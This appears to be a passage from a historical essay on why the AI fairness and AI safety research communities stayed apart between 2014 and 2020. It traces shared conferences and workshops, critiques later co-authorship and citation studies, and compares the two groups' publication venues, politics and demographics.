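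Microsoft also employed both Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired a panel on long-term AI futures for the field's main professional society, and the fairness researchers Crawford, Dwork and Hanna Wallach. Their presence in one company shows that corporate loyalties did not divide the communities. But researchers in large companies can choose most of their collaborators, and a shared employer gave them no particular reason to choose each other.

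### Puerto Rico and Montreal in 2015

Three weeks after the first FAT/ML workshop, the Future of Life Institute held the Puerto Rico meeting that produced its research agenda. The programme in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) covers economics, human-level AI, a possible "intelligence explosion" and law. The caption of the group photograph names about 80 people, including Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Russell and Musk but not Barocas, Hardt, Crawford or Whittaker.

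The conference did include people who could have discussed discrimination. Calo gave the opening talk on law. David Vladeck had spent nearly four years running consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Howie Lempel, who advised Good Ventures on catastrophic risks, had worked for public defenders in New Orleans and for the American Civil Liberties Union's prison project. But the law session's published questions were about liability for self-driving cars, criminal uses of AI, and military and financial systems. The eleven organisers were all scientists, and none was a lawyer or a sociologist. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that the letter and the research priorities reflected much of what the attendees had discussed, which helps explain the gap in the later agenda.

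In December 2015, a symposium called "Algorithms Among Us" brought the subjects closer together. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence describes its background in *Machine Learning Futures* (2016). At the banquet after NIPS 2014, the conference that hosted the first FAT/ML workshop, a few researchers discussed how to respond to public fears about superintelligence. They agreed that they should join the debate before somebody else spoke for them. Lawrence's own priorities were privacy and data. Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan proposed the symposium, and the next year's organisers accepted it.

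The programme in CSER's *NIPS 2015* (2015) started with near-term issues and ended with long-term ones. Dwork, one of the founders of technical fairness research, sat on both the first panel, about making AI beneficial in the near term, and the last, about what to research now in case human-level AI succeeds. On the last panel, Dwork discussed long-term AI with Shane Legg of DeepMind, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute and Bostrom, one of the best-known theorists of superintelligence.

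Dwork may have been there mainly as an expert on privacy. In their description, the organisers list privacy, military robotics, employment and liability as the main social questions, and leave out fairness. The most useful discussion seems to have been about interpretability. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, recalls Percy Liang of Stanford arguing that the public needed to know what these systems were doing. Yann LeCun of Facebook saw robustness as the main benefit of interpretability, and thought researchers could get it by other means. Dwork wanted interpretability defined more clearly before anyone drew conclusions. Krakovna, who had helped organise the symposium and was working on interpretability, agreed that the definition needed more work.

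Lawrence wrote that the meeting had gone well but that more was needed to bridge the different fields. The next large meeting was at New York University in January 2016, at LeCun's suggestion. The Future of Life Institute reported in *The Future of AI* (2016) that Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, asked for AI that would "benefit the many, not the few". Six months later Crawford and Whittaker held their symposium at the same university. People who worried about advanced AI could therefore meet in New York, even though they had no institute there.

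### The White House workshops of 2016

In May 2016 Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and senior White House adviser who had spoken at the first FAT/ML workshop, announced four public White House workshops on AI. *White House Announces Artificial Intelligence Workshops and Working Group* (2016) lists their dates and cities. Together, the workshops came closer than any private meeting to covering both communities' concerns.

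| Date | City | Subject | Speakers with ties to fairness research | Speakers with ties to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | Crawford | None reported |
| 7 June | Washington | AI for social good | Hanna Wallach | Horvitz, Tom Dietterich |
| 27–28 June | Pittsburgh | Safety and control | Felten, Anupam Datta | Amodei, Mallah, Horvitz, Dietterich |
| 7 July | New York | Near-term social and economic effects | Crawford, Whittaker, Latanya Sweeney | Mustafa Suleyman |

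Conn watched all four and covered the first two in *The White House Considers the Future of AI* (2016). In Seattle, Oren Etzioni opened by arguing that there was plenty of time to deal with artificial general intelligence, so people should work on jobs and privacy first. Crawford talked about accountability and the difficulty of seeing inside a "black box". In Washington, two White House officials, Roy Austin and Lynn Overmann, described biased software in policing and criminal justice. Wallach explained how computer scientists and social scientists often talk past each other.

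Dietterich, who had been in Puerto Rico, gave an example from another field. Volunteer birdwatchers go where they expect to find birds, and police patrol where they expect to find criminals, so both collect biased samples. Researchers can estimate and correct the bias if observers visit enough different places, but not if the bias is extreme. The same statistics can help in both cases, although the people police observe can end up with criminal records.

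Pittsburgh was the safety community's best opportunity. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists Amodei and Mallah at the smaller technical workshop on the first day. The public workshop followed on 28 June, with 17 technical experts, according to Spice (2016). They included people from Uber, the American military and the car-parts maker ZF. Most worked on software, robots or verification, and had no particular connection to MIRI or Open Philanthropy. As with Baum's "presentists", the safety community was meeting more mainstream computer scientists than fairness researchers.

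Datta was an exception. He had worked with Michael Tschantz on the experiment that found gender differences in Google's job ads. In Pittsburgh, the organisers put him in a session on mathematical models. Nine days later, GeekWire mentioned a similar finding in its report on the New York workshop. Discrimination was a main subject there, so a researcher whose work fit both events had to speak under one heading or the other.

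According to the AI Now Institute's *2016 Symposium* page, the New York workshop began with a closed meeting of 100 experts on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare. A public evening followed. Sweeney, a Harvard privacy researcher, described finding that Google showed ads offering arrest records in searches for Black-sounding names. GeekWire reports that Sweeney then compared AI with physical products, which often go through safety testing, and suggested that some AI systems might need something similar, a proposal that a safety engineer in Pittsburgh could also have made. Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, was there to discuss oversight of the company's health projects.

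By August, Conn had noticed that researchers who kept insisting the workshops should cover only short-term issues also brought up control, transparency and bias when they described their own work. Conn thought these subjects would matter for advanced AI too. Conn sat through many hours of talks, so this is good evidence that the subjects overlapped. It is weaker evidence that the communities were close, because Conn worked for a safety institute and tended to treat present harms as early versions of future ones. When an engineer admitted that his traffic-light system had at first ignored pedestrians, Conn concluded that a similar oversight could be far worse with stronger AI, whereas someone studying police software would more likely have asked who was already being hurt.

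The workshops contributed to a White House report that October. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising" because the report supported research on longer-term capabilities and their risks. AI Now grew from a single event into an annual symposium and then an institute. The series gave both communities official attention, but holding the safety and social effects workshops in separate cities did little to make the communities work together. It may even have strengthened the impression that safety and social effects were separate subjects, even though Felten was at both workshops.

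### The Partnership on AI, Asilomar and AIES

In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the next shared organisation, the Partnership on AI, to develop good practice and discuss AI's effects on society. Its board soon included Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union. Data & Society, Upturn and the Future of Humanity Institute joined in 2017. Membership gave these groups a common forum but did not commit them to joint research.

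The Future of Life Institute held its next conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. This time Crawford and Whittaker came. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists more than 150 participants, but not Barocas, Hardt or Dwork. Calo returned, and Reid Hoffman attended just as he was helping to launch the ethics fund.

The sessions mixed people to some extent. Crawford discussed AI and law with Calo, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Kent Walker, Google's general counsel. Anthony Romero, the head of the American Civil Liberties Union, shared a policy panel with Martin Rees, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Both panels were on the last morning, in a session on making laws, treaties and algorithms "more fair, ethical and efficient". The panel on the technical research agenda, held the previous afternoon, included Amodei, Krakovna, Legg and others from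 AI safety, but nobody from the fairness community. Crawford and Whittaker could therefore contribute as experts on society and law without having much say over which technical problems came first.

*Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), one participant's account, jokes that the organisers surrounded an afternoon on superintelligence with talks about weapons, biased algorithms and unemployed Go players to give respectable researchers an excuse to attend. One popular talk was about "breaking the taboo" on safety research. The joke suggests that some safety supporters valued the other subjects partly because they made superintelligence easier to discuss. But the post also treats transparency as a serious problem for both parole software and superintelligence. It describes a prisoner who can't find out why software advised against parole and a superintelligence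 whose real aims nobody can inspect.

The participants also debated a draft set of principles over lunch. The discussion went smoothly at the blogger's table, but some other tables reportedly argued fiercely. Under the 23 Asilomar AI Principles that followed, an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should provide an explanation that a person can audit. The principles also mention privacy, dignity and shared benefits. None names discrimination, the fairness community's central subject, although two leading members of that community attended, compared with none in the Puerto Rico photograph.

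The first AIES conference, on AI, ethics and society, took place in New Orleans in February 2018. Two of its four chairs had been in Puerto Rico: Francesca Rossi of IBM and Huw Price of Cambridge, another co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The conference papers included one by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh on the dangers of an AI race and one by Brian Hu Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell on removing bias from trained models. Unlike the earlier conferences, AIES was a regular academic meeting where either community could present research. But FAT* opened in New York three weeks later, which gave fairness researchers with one paper and money for one trip an obvious alternative.

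Distance explains little of this record. Bostrom went to Montreal, Crawford went to Seattle and Asilomar, and Suleyman went from London to New York. Invitations probably mattered more. Organisers mostly filled their programmes through people they already knew, which left them with the same contacts when they planned the next meeting.

### People who worked in both fields

People attended the other community's meetings more often than they did its research. Calo spoke in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar and had written with Crawford, but he thought worrying about an AI apocalypse was a distraction. Suleyman, an executive rather than a researcher, helped organise a safety conference and answered questions about accountability in New York. Dwork appeared beside Bostrom, but this did not lead to a research programme on advanced AI.

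A few computer scientists worked on both fairness and safety. Weller attended the Puerto Rico meeting, organised the NIPS symposium and spoke at Asilomar as a grant winner on value learning (getting machines to infer what people want). In the same year, he and others published "From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification", which proposed that a group might reasonably accept different treatment if its members preferred the results.

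Liang had a Future of Life Institute grant too. In 2018 he, Tatsunori Hashimoto and others published "Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization", about a problem close to Amodei's worry over accents. If a speech recogniser works badly for a minority accent, those speakers may stop using it. The company then collects less of their speech, and the next version works even worse for them. The paper's method limits the error for any sufficiently large group, even when nobody knows who belongs to it. Amodei had described bad performance on accents as a failure of robustness, and Liang and Hashimoto treated it as unfairness as well.

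The closest collaboration came from Berkeley. Milli, one of Open Philanthropy's fellows, presented "The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" at FAT* in 2019 with Hardt, John Miller and Anca Dragan of the Center for Human-Compatible AI. They studied what happens when people change their behaviour to get a better score, for example by opening extra credit cards because a lender's formula rewards it. The lender can respond by requiring a higher score, but some applicants who would have repaid must then spend money to look creditworthy, and this can cost disadvantaged groups more. The paper combined AI safety's concern with gamed objectives and the fairness question of who pays for the remedy. Hardt had worked in the same Google group as Amodei, but no such paper came out of it, whereas at Berkeley he and Dragan were both supervising Milli.

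## Where each community published and with whom

Milli, Hardt and Dragan brought the two subjects together in 2019 in a computer science paper, a form they already knew how to write. Most members of the two communities did not share a form of publication. A law professor who published in a law review and a safety researcher who posted on a web forum were unlikely to come across each other's work, even if they were open to it.

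### Outlets before 2020

Fairness researchers mostly kept publishing where they had earlier in their careers. Barocas and Selbst made their case about employment law in a law article, ProPublica's reporters published the COMPAS investigation as journalism, and computer scientists such as Hardt presented at machine-learning conferences. The FAT/ML workshops began bringing these people together in 2014, and in 2018 they got their own peer-reviewed conference, FAT*.

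Safety researchers inherited fewer established venues than fairness researchers did, and they had no peer-reviewed conference of their own. MIRI was outside the universities, and its early supporters wrote for LessWrong and institute websites. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018. Even *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which addressed machine-learning researchers, circulated as a preprint, and Roytburg and Miller still cited it as one nine years later.

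This contrast is easy to exaggerate. Until 2018 the fairness community had no such conference either, only a workshop. It also shared work informally. Grimmelmann, for example, reviewed Barocas and Selbst's article three months after they posted it online. Law students edit most American law reviews, so much legal writing on fairness never went through scientific peer review.

Some safety researchers did publish in academic outlets. The bibliography of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh includes "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper by Yudkowsky and three co-authors about machines that let people correct them. It appeared at "Artificial Intelligence and Ethics", a workshop of AAAI, the field's main professional society. Two years later, Kaj Sotala published an article on the rapid development of superintelligence in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal. Any academic could read these papers, but a fairness researcher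 would have had no particular reason to look for them there.

The communities also had different worries about publication. The accountability principles called for developers to publish more about their systems, while OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of misuse. Jess Whittlestone and Aviv Ovadya discussed this conflict the same year at a NeurIPS workshop on AI for social good. They concluded, in a passage that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote, that the risks depend on what researchers release, when, and to whom. They weighed malicious use against concentration of power, so at least one paper from the period addressed both communities' worries about openness.

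### What the forums did for newcomers

The safety community posted finished work on forums, but people also learned there which problems seemed important before they wrote anything themselves. Ahmed and colleagues begin their 2024 study with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds online debates about the future of humanity. The student chooses a career because of those debates, joins a company that builds language models, and keeps reading safety papers posted to the same forums.

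Ahmed and colleagues describe the 2020s, so each practice has to be dated separately to show whether it existed before 2020. Forums clearly did, and so did career advice, since Brundage's guide came out in 2017. Forecasting mattered by 2016 at the latest, when Karnofsky's case for funding AI safety relied partly on it. The study's material on prize competitions is less useful here because it describes a community that had become much larger and richer, partly through 2022 grants from the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

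It also matters that Ahmed had worked on the fairness side. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre where she gave a talk on the research, lists earlier jobs for her at Upturn and the AI Now Institute. According to DBLP, a computer science bibliography, the study appeared in a special issue called "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power". This is no reason to dismiss the study, since an outsider may well notice habits that members take for granted. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so it is hard to say how unusual the forums were. Fairness researchers had informal channels too, such as the message that offered Data & Society's staff tickets to the AI Now symposium.

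### Citations before 2020

*Concrete Problems* pointed its readers to some fairness research, even though the forums where that research appeared could have kept it out of sight. It did not point them to the law article by Barocas and Selbst. This omission fits the idea that format mattered, because computer scientists are more likely to come across a computer science paper than a law article. But it is only one omission, and the paper's fairness references weren't limited to mathematics.

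The reading lists and yearly literature reviews that safety writers compiled between 2016 and 2019 can help show how typical this was. If they left out bias research without explanation, that would mean little, because a list on one subject omits nearly every other. A stated reason, such as that bias was unimportant or that other people were already working on it, would mean much more, because it would show that the compiler had at least considered where the boundary should be.

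There are few documented cases of fairness researchers engaging with safety work. The clearest is Raji and Dobbe's response to *Concrete Problems*, which works through the paper in detail. The only broader evidence comes from two later studies of thousands of papers.

### Who wrote papers together after 2020

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers whose main topic was something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. To study collaboration, they dropped everyone with only one paper, leaving 4,564 authors, and linked any two who had written a paper together.

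The main result is a homophily of 83.1 per cent. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 per cent. This looks like a wide gap between the two communities.

The labels behind the figure are less reliable. A paper's score is its number of safety keywords divided by its total number of keywords, and an author's score combines all of their papers. One stray word can therefore turn a specialist into a "mixed" author, and the safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "validation", which could easily appear in a paper about fair lending. When Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on a hand-labelled sample, the ethics list wrongly matched 56 per cent of the papers it should have excluded. The language model later removed many irrelevant papers, but the keywords still determined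 whether a paper counted as safety or ethics.

By this method, 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors are mixed, compared with 18.3 per cent of all 20,690 authors. The share probably rises with an author's number of papers because each new abstract is another chance to use a word from the other list.

The mixed authors also seem to vanish from the headline figure, as a little arithmetic shows. For every 100 links between the fields, 73.5 per cent implies about 277 links between two safety authors, and 68.2 per cent implies about 214 between two ethics authors. Then

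(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 491 / 591 = 83.1%,

which is exactly the published total and leaves no room for a third group. Nor can the cross-field links join a purely safety author to a purely ethics author. If two such people wrote a paper together, its keywords would count for both of them, and at least one would stop being pure. The calculation must apparently have put authors with mixed records on one side or the other. If so, 83.1 per cent is not the share of collaborations between exclusive specialists, which is how Roytburg and Miller describe it.

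A more basic problem is that writing a paper together makes two people's labels more alike. If they write about reward hacking, for example, both receive the paper's safety keywords. Some homophily would therefore appear even if people chose their co-authors without regard to field. The published figure was well beyond chance in both of Roytburg and Miller's null models. But shuffling labels and rewiring links also remove the built-in connection between labels and shared papers, so the models underestimate how much homophily to expect by chance. A stricter test would label each pair of authors using only the papers they did not write together.

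The second result concerns how many co-authorship steps separate two people. Direct co-authors are one step apart, and a person and their co-author's co-author are two steps apart. The table gives the share of pairs connected within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | Average for the same field | One from each field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
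| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 19.3% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that five steps connect only 16.9 per cent of cross-field pairs, against the 21.5 per cent they would expect if the labels were shuffled. But the average for pairs within a field, 19.3 per cent, is also below 21.5 per cent, so distance between the fields can't explain the whole shortfall. One possible reason is that shuffling assigns "safety" and "ethics" labels to mixed authors, who tend to have written more and so know more people.

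Two ethics authors are also less likely to be connected within five steps than an ethics author and a safety author are. Ethics researchers seem to work in small groups that seldom write with one another, so the cross-field number alone would overstate the divide between ethics and safety. The simplest comparison is between the last two columns, which differ by 2.4 percentage points at five steps and by 1.0 at seven, where the difference is no longer statistically significant.

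The third result is that a few people connect the two fields. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors, about 228 people, are on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but the figure is 86.4 per cent even with shuffled labels. For the top 1 per cent, about 46 people, it is 58.0 per cent, against 52.9 per cent with shuffled labels. Most of the concentration comes from the network having a few very prolific authors, as research networks usually do. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the top 1 per cent's share fell to zero in both the real and the shuffled network.

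The two fields were probably somewhat separate between 2020 and 2025, though it is hard to say by how much. The true gap could be larger than the study found, because the study counts only conference papers and so leaves out any safety researcher who wrote for the Alignment Forum and never submitted to a conference. Roughly a third of the papers come from conferences on language technology, and many concern the large language models that dominated research after 2020.

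None of this can explain a distance that existed in 2015. Roytburg and Miller conclude that separate conferences, funding and departments sustain the divide, but their study has no data on funding or departments. They may be right, though a network of co-authors would look much the same if researchers had simply worked on the subjects they liked. Roytburg and Miller published the final version in July 2026 in the proceedings of a new conference meant for both safety and ethics.

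### How often papers discussed the other field

Co-authorship doesn't show whether researchers read each other's work, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined something closer to that question. For ethics, they took all 1,775 papers from FAT* (later FAccT) and AIES since both conferences began in 2018. For safety, they collected 1,780 papers by combining an existing collection of peer-reviewed papers with work, including preprints, from 35 organisations and a number of individuals.

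They used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions) and integration (how far it treats the two fields' concerns as connected). A score of 3 or more counted as high. They excluded 19 papers whose full text was not online.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
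| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 | 48 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 | 38 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 | 6 |

Of the papers, 95.4 per cent were disengaged and 32 were openly confrontational. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational. Forty per cent of safety papers mentioned the other field at least once, compared with 25 per cent of ethics papers.

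Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring does not require refusal. A paper on fair credit scores that never mentions AI safety gets the lowest mark for engagement, as does a safety paper that covers privacy without discussing ethics as a field. Most papers in most fields don't discuss neighbouring fields. Judging whether 95.4 per cent is unusual would require the same figure for another pair of fields, such as fairness and robotics.

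The two collections don't match the two communities very well either. AIES took papers from both communities, so the ethics half should include the 2018 paper by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh on the dangers of an AI race. It does include another paper from that conference, on making reinforcement-learning agents less greedy, which fits the safety agenda. The safety half includes general research from large laboratories, such as "Consistency Models", a paper on a faster way to generate images that readers wouldn't expect to take a position on AI ethics.

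To check the model's scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes, and 100 random disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two coders agree on 80 per cent of papers and chance alone would produce 60 per cent, κ is 0.5. In the first round, κ was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their scores if the reasons persuaded them. κ rose to 0.68 and 0.62. This is a sensible way to reach a judgement, but the higher values don't measure independent agreement, because the researchers had read the model's reasons before rescoring.

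The sample of 100 also leaves the small categories uncertain. If just 1 per cent of the disengaged papers belonged in another category, that would be about 34 papers, more than the 32 counted as confrontational. That count is therefore less reliable than the main finding that discussion of the other field was rare, which no plausible error would overturn.

The study offers little evidence about the years before 2020. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report engagement only for the whole period, so their figures don't show 2018 and 2019 separately. The first FAT* had 17 peer-reviewed papers, fewer than 2 per cent of the 942 they took from that conference. The two confrontational papers they cite as illustrations are from 2022 and 2024. Their released annotated data should allow someone to count the early years separately, but if the overall rates of engagement held in those years, any result would be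 based on a handful of papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh publish one chart by year, which shows the average similarity between safety and ethics papers rising over time. To measure similarity, a program turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. The average rose mostly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. This suggests that the two literatures differed more in subject around 2018 than they do now, which fits the threat-model explanation. The chart doesn't show who was reading whom, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have made recent papers sound alike.

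### Did publication habits cause the distance?

The order of events suggests that the separate venues were at first a result of the split. LessWrong and its predecessor were running years before the first FAT/ML workshop, so nobody can have set them up to avoid fairness researchers. A better explanation is that academic computer scientists did not want the work, which gave safety researchers good reason to write for each other. In a retrospective article, Transformer quotes David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, as saying that until recently most academics considered the field "very fringe". Nilsson's remark about losing respectability, which Baum cited at the time, also supports this explanation.

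Publication habits are more a part of the separate-origins explanation than a rival to it. Lawyers wrote law articles and bloggers wrote posts because they always had. The forums reflected a distance from computer science as a whole that existed before fairness researchers arrived.

Once the habits existed, they could well have prolonged the separation. Transformer, citing a 2023 post by Krueger, reports three reasons that safety researchers outside academia gave for not publishing at machine-learning conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. The first reason results from having a small circle and also keeps it small. The second is about training. None of the three mentions ethics research or any dislike of it. Transformer is mostly funded by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so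 its criticism of the safety community's insularity at least goes against its funder's likely preferences.

Researchers also told Transformer that peer review is too slow for a field where three months can make a result obsolete, but this reason does not apply to the earlier period. It makes sense for someone who expects superhuman AI within a few years. In 2016, when Open Philanthropy was looking 20 years ahead, most safety researchers could have waited three months for a conference.

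A lack of suitable reviewers is more likely to have mattered then. The recent journal announcement *an alignment journal coming soon* attributes some of the gaps in peer review for research on AI alignment, the effort to make systems do what people intend, to this lack. A theoretical paper on corrigibility would have been an odd submission to a fairness conference in 2018, and reviewers there would have been right to say they could not judge it.

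Everyone in Roytburg and Miller's network published at academic conferences, often the same ones, but some separation remained, so a shared format was not enough to bring people together. It would be useful to know how separate safety and ethics authors are within a single conference such as NeurIPS, where they face the same reviewers and deadline. If they were still far apart there, venues could hardly be the main reason for the separation.

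But a shared format seems to have helped researchers who wanted to work on both subjects. Weller, Liang and Milli all did so before 2020, as computer scientists writing papers with models and proofs. A lawyer interested in the control of advanced AI had a harder time. Few safety researchers published in law reviews, forum posts would have counted for little in a law professor's career, and the first AIES conference was not held until February 2018.

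## Politics, class and who belonged to each community

In a 2017 essay, O'Neil attributed people's attitudes to future AI to their money, gender, race and influence. Crawford had made a similar remark about affluent white men a year earlier. Explanations like these usually combine several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim about the two groups | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
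| They had different party politics | Members of both placing themselves differently on the same political scale |
| They had different theories of politics: one trusted experts to reform institutions, the other wanted to change who holds power | Texts or survey answers from before 2020 about how change happens |
| They differed in wealth and class | Incomes, schooling and family background for both |
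| They differed in race and gender | Figures for both, set against the fields they recruited from |

A difference between the two communities can help explain their separation only if it affected whom people chose to work with. Surgeons and nurses, for example, differ in pay and gender but work together every day.

### What the surveys cover

Effective altruists surveyed their own movement in most years from 2014. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* (Hurford, Reese and colleagues) analysed responses from 813 people who described themselves as effective altruists. The later figures come from the *EA Survey 2017 Series* (Gertsch and Barnett, 2017), Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* and Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, which also gives some results for earlier years.

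| Year | Respondents | Left or centre-left | Male | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 | Not reported | 75% | Not reported |
| 2017 | 1,837 | 65% | 70% | 89% |
| 2018 | 2,607 | 71% | 67% | 89% |
| 2019 | 2,513 | 72% | 71% | 87% |

The apparent move to the left after 2017 is mostly due to a change in how responses were counted. The 2017 figure includes people who preferred not to answer, and without them it would be about 69 per cent. The 2018 figure was first published as 62 per cent because it also included them. The race figures are a little uncertain too, since Rethink Charity later gave 78 per cent for 2017.

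The organisers spread these surveys through mailing lists, Facebook groups and websites such as LessWrong, so the samples were not random. The surveys also cover a much wider group than AI safety. In 2019 more people named global poverty or climate change as a top priority than named AI, according to another post in Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*. However, Rethink Charity found that the 296 respondents who had worked at an effective altruist organisation were demographically similar to the rest, so the results do not only describe casual supporters.

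The evidence on the fairness side is much thinner. For *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), Laufer, Jain and colleagues emailed 918 people who had been authors, reviewers or organisers for the conference between 2018 and 2021, and 60 replied. The replies came after the open disputes had begun, and people with strong views about the conference were probably more likely to answer. The survey does not allow a year-by-year comparison with the effective altruists.

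### Party politics

Both groups leaned left. Of the 54 people who told Laufer and colleagues their politics, 67 per cent chose "liberal", nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian", and the rest wrote in their own answer, most often "socialist". The survey of effective altruists used a different scale, so its 72 per cent can't be compared directly with the 67 per cent, but there were hardly any conservatives in either group. In 2019, just over 3 per cent of effective altruists were on the right or centre-right.

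A rough comparison using the 2017 survey offers only weak evidence that effective altruists who prioritised AI were further right than the rest. Gertsch and Barnett compared 682 respondents on the left with 212 who chose another position. AI was a top or near-top cause for 42 per cent of the first group and 47 per cent of the second, or about 286 and 100 people. The left therefore made up 74 per cent of those who gave AI high priority, compared with 76 per cent of everyone in the comparison. With groups of this size, the five-point gap could easily be chance.

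In the same survey, 83 per cent of respondents in the Bay Area, home to most of the American safety organisations, were on the left, despite the area's reputation for libertarians. This was the highest share among the five largest cities or regions, though the differences between places were not statistically significant.

Libertarians are the only political group that may have been more common on one side. They made up 8.7 per cent of effective altruists in 2017, while the FAccT sample of 54 people contained none. If the share at FAccT had been the same, a random sample of that size would have contained no libertarians less than 1 per cent of the time. The FAccT sample was not random, but the difference is probably real. It could explain why some people on the fairness side found the other group's politics strange, but not why most of the left-leaning majority in each group had no contact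 with their counterparts in the other.

### Reform by experts or a change in who holds power

People who vote for the same party can disagree about whether better software helps. The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019 used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were. A reformer would replace cost with a better measure. A structural critic might ask why a company's secret score decided who got extra care, and why less money was spent on Black patients in the first place. That critic would have had a reason to avoid AI safety, because having experts at large laboratories write better objectives leaves the laboratories in charge.

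There is some evidence that leading safety supporters preferred to work through experts and insiders. In 2016 Karnofsky thought regulation would be premature, and Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI came with a seat on OpenAI's board. Effective altruists also put other causes ahead of politics. In the 2017 comparison, about 27 per cent rated politics as a top or near-top cause, while about 77 per cent rated poverty that highly. But "politics" could mean almost anything in that question, and nobody seems to have asked safety researchers how they thought social change happens.

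People in the fairness community disagreed among themselves. One respondent to Laufer and colleagues described a tension between people who valued incremental progress and people who believed "the only meaningful progress will be revolutionary". Another objected that papers tended to improve a technology a little at a time without asking whether anyone should use it. A third had heard people speak "with true disdain towards engineers". These comments date from after 2020, but the disagreement is older. In 2016, the FAT/ML organisers asked whether it was dangerous to treat fairness as a computational problem. Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum called solving bias in AI a "seductive diversion" in the title of a 2018 essay, which Laufer and colleagues cite.

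If different theories of power had kept the communities apart, the reformers among fairness researchers should have been much closer to AI safety than the structural critics were. The record before 2020 only partly supports this. Liang, Weller and Milli, who worked on both subjects, all wrote technical papers of the reforming kind. But so did Hardt, who apparently had no part in the safety work at Google. Crawford and Whittaker, both known for studying power, went to the Asilomar conference in 2017, while Hardt and Dwork did not. Invitations may account for some of this, but different theories of power are not a very good explanation for the separation if they don't predict who attended.

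### Money and education

The safety community had some very rich donors, but its ordinary supporters were mostly young and many were students. In a 2014 survey of effective altruists, the average age was under 27. Respondents had given a median of $450 to charity the year before, while the mean was $8,906 because a few people gave very large sums. The median income of non-students was $50,000 among those who reached the survey through LessWrong and $29,400 among those who came through the movement's main Facebook group. These are not the incomes of a wealthy class, although people this young may have wealthy parents or highly paid careers ahead.

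Education is a better indicator of advantage. By 2019, 94 per cent had a degree or were studying for one. Of the 1,556 people who named their undergraduate university, 20 per cent had attended one of the world's top 20.

Fairness researchers probably had similar advantages. Laufer and colleagues do not report incomes or universities, but the field's early members worked at places such as Princeton, New York University, Microsoft and Google. The published findings on both groups leave out what people's parents did and how much money they grew up with, which a comparison of class would require. Without that information, the claim that the two groups came from different classes rests mainly on impressions of a few prominent people.

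### Gender and race

Effective altruism was mostly white and male, and 62 per cent of those who gave both their race and gender in 2019 were white men. But machine learning, the discipline from which both communities recruited their computer scientists, was even more male. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 524 researchers who had published at one of the field's two leading conferences. Of those surveyed, in September and October 2019, 91 per cent were men. AI safety may have been closer to machine learning in its gender balance, since 84.5 per cent of the people who came to the 2014 survey from LessWrong were men.

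For the fairness community, Laufer and colleagues' summary of their respondents gives no breakdown by gender or race, but they report that 23 of 55 people, or 42 per cent, belonged to a marginalised or disadvantaged group. This figure is not comparable with the 38 per cent of effective altruists who were not white men, because a white man with a disability could have answered yes to Laufer and colleagues' question and a white woman could have answered no.

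Some of the best-known fairness research came from Black women, including Buolamwini and Gebru's study of face analysis and Sweeney's work on search advertisements. Gebru also helped found Black in AI, a network for Black researchers, in 2017. So people around the fairness community were already organising around race before the public disputes. But the network was a response to the shortage of Black researchers in AI research as a whole, and AI safety was a very small part of that field.

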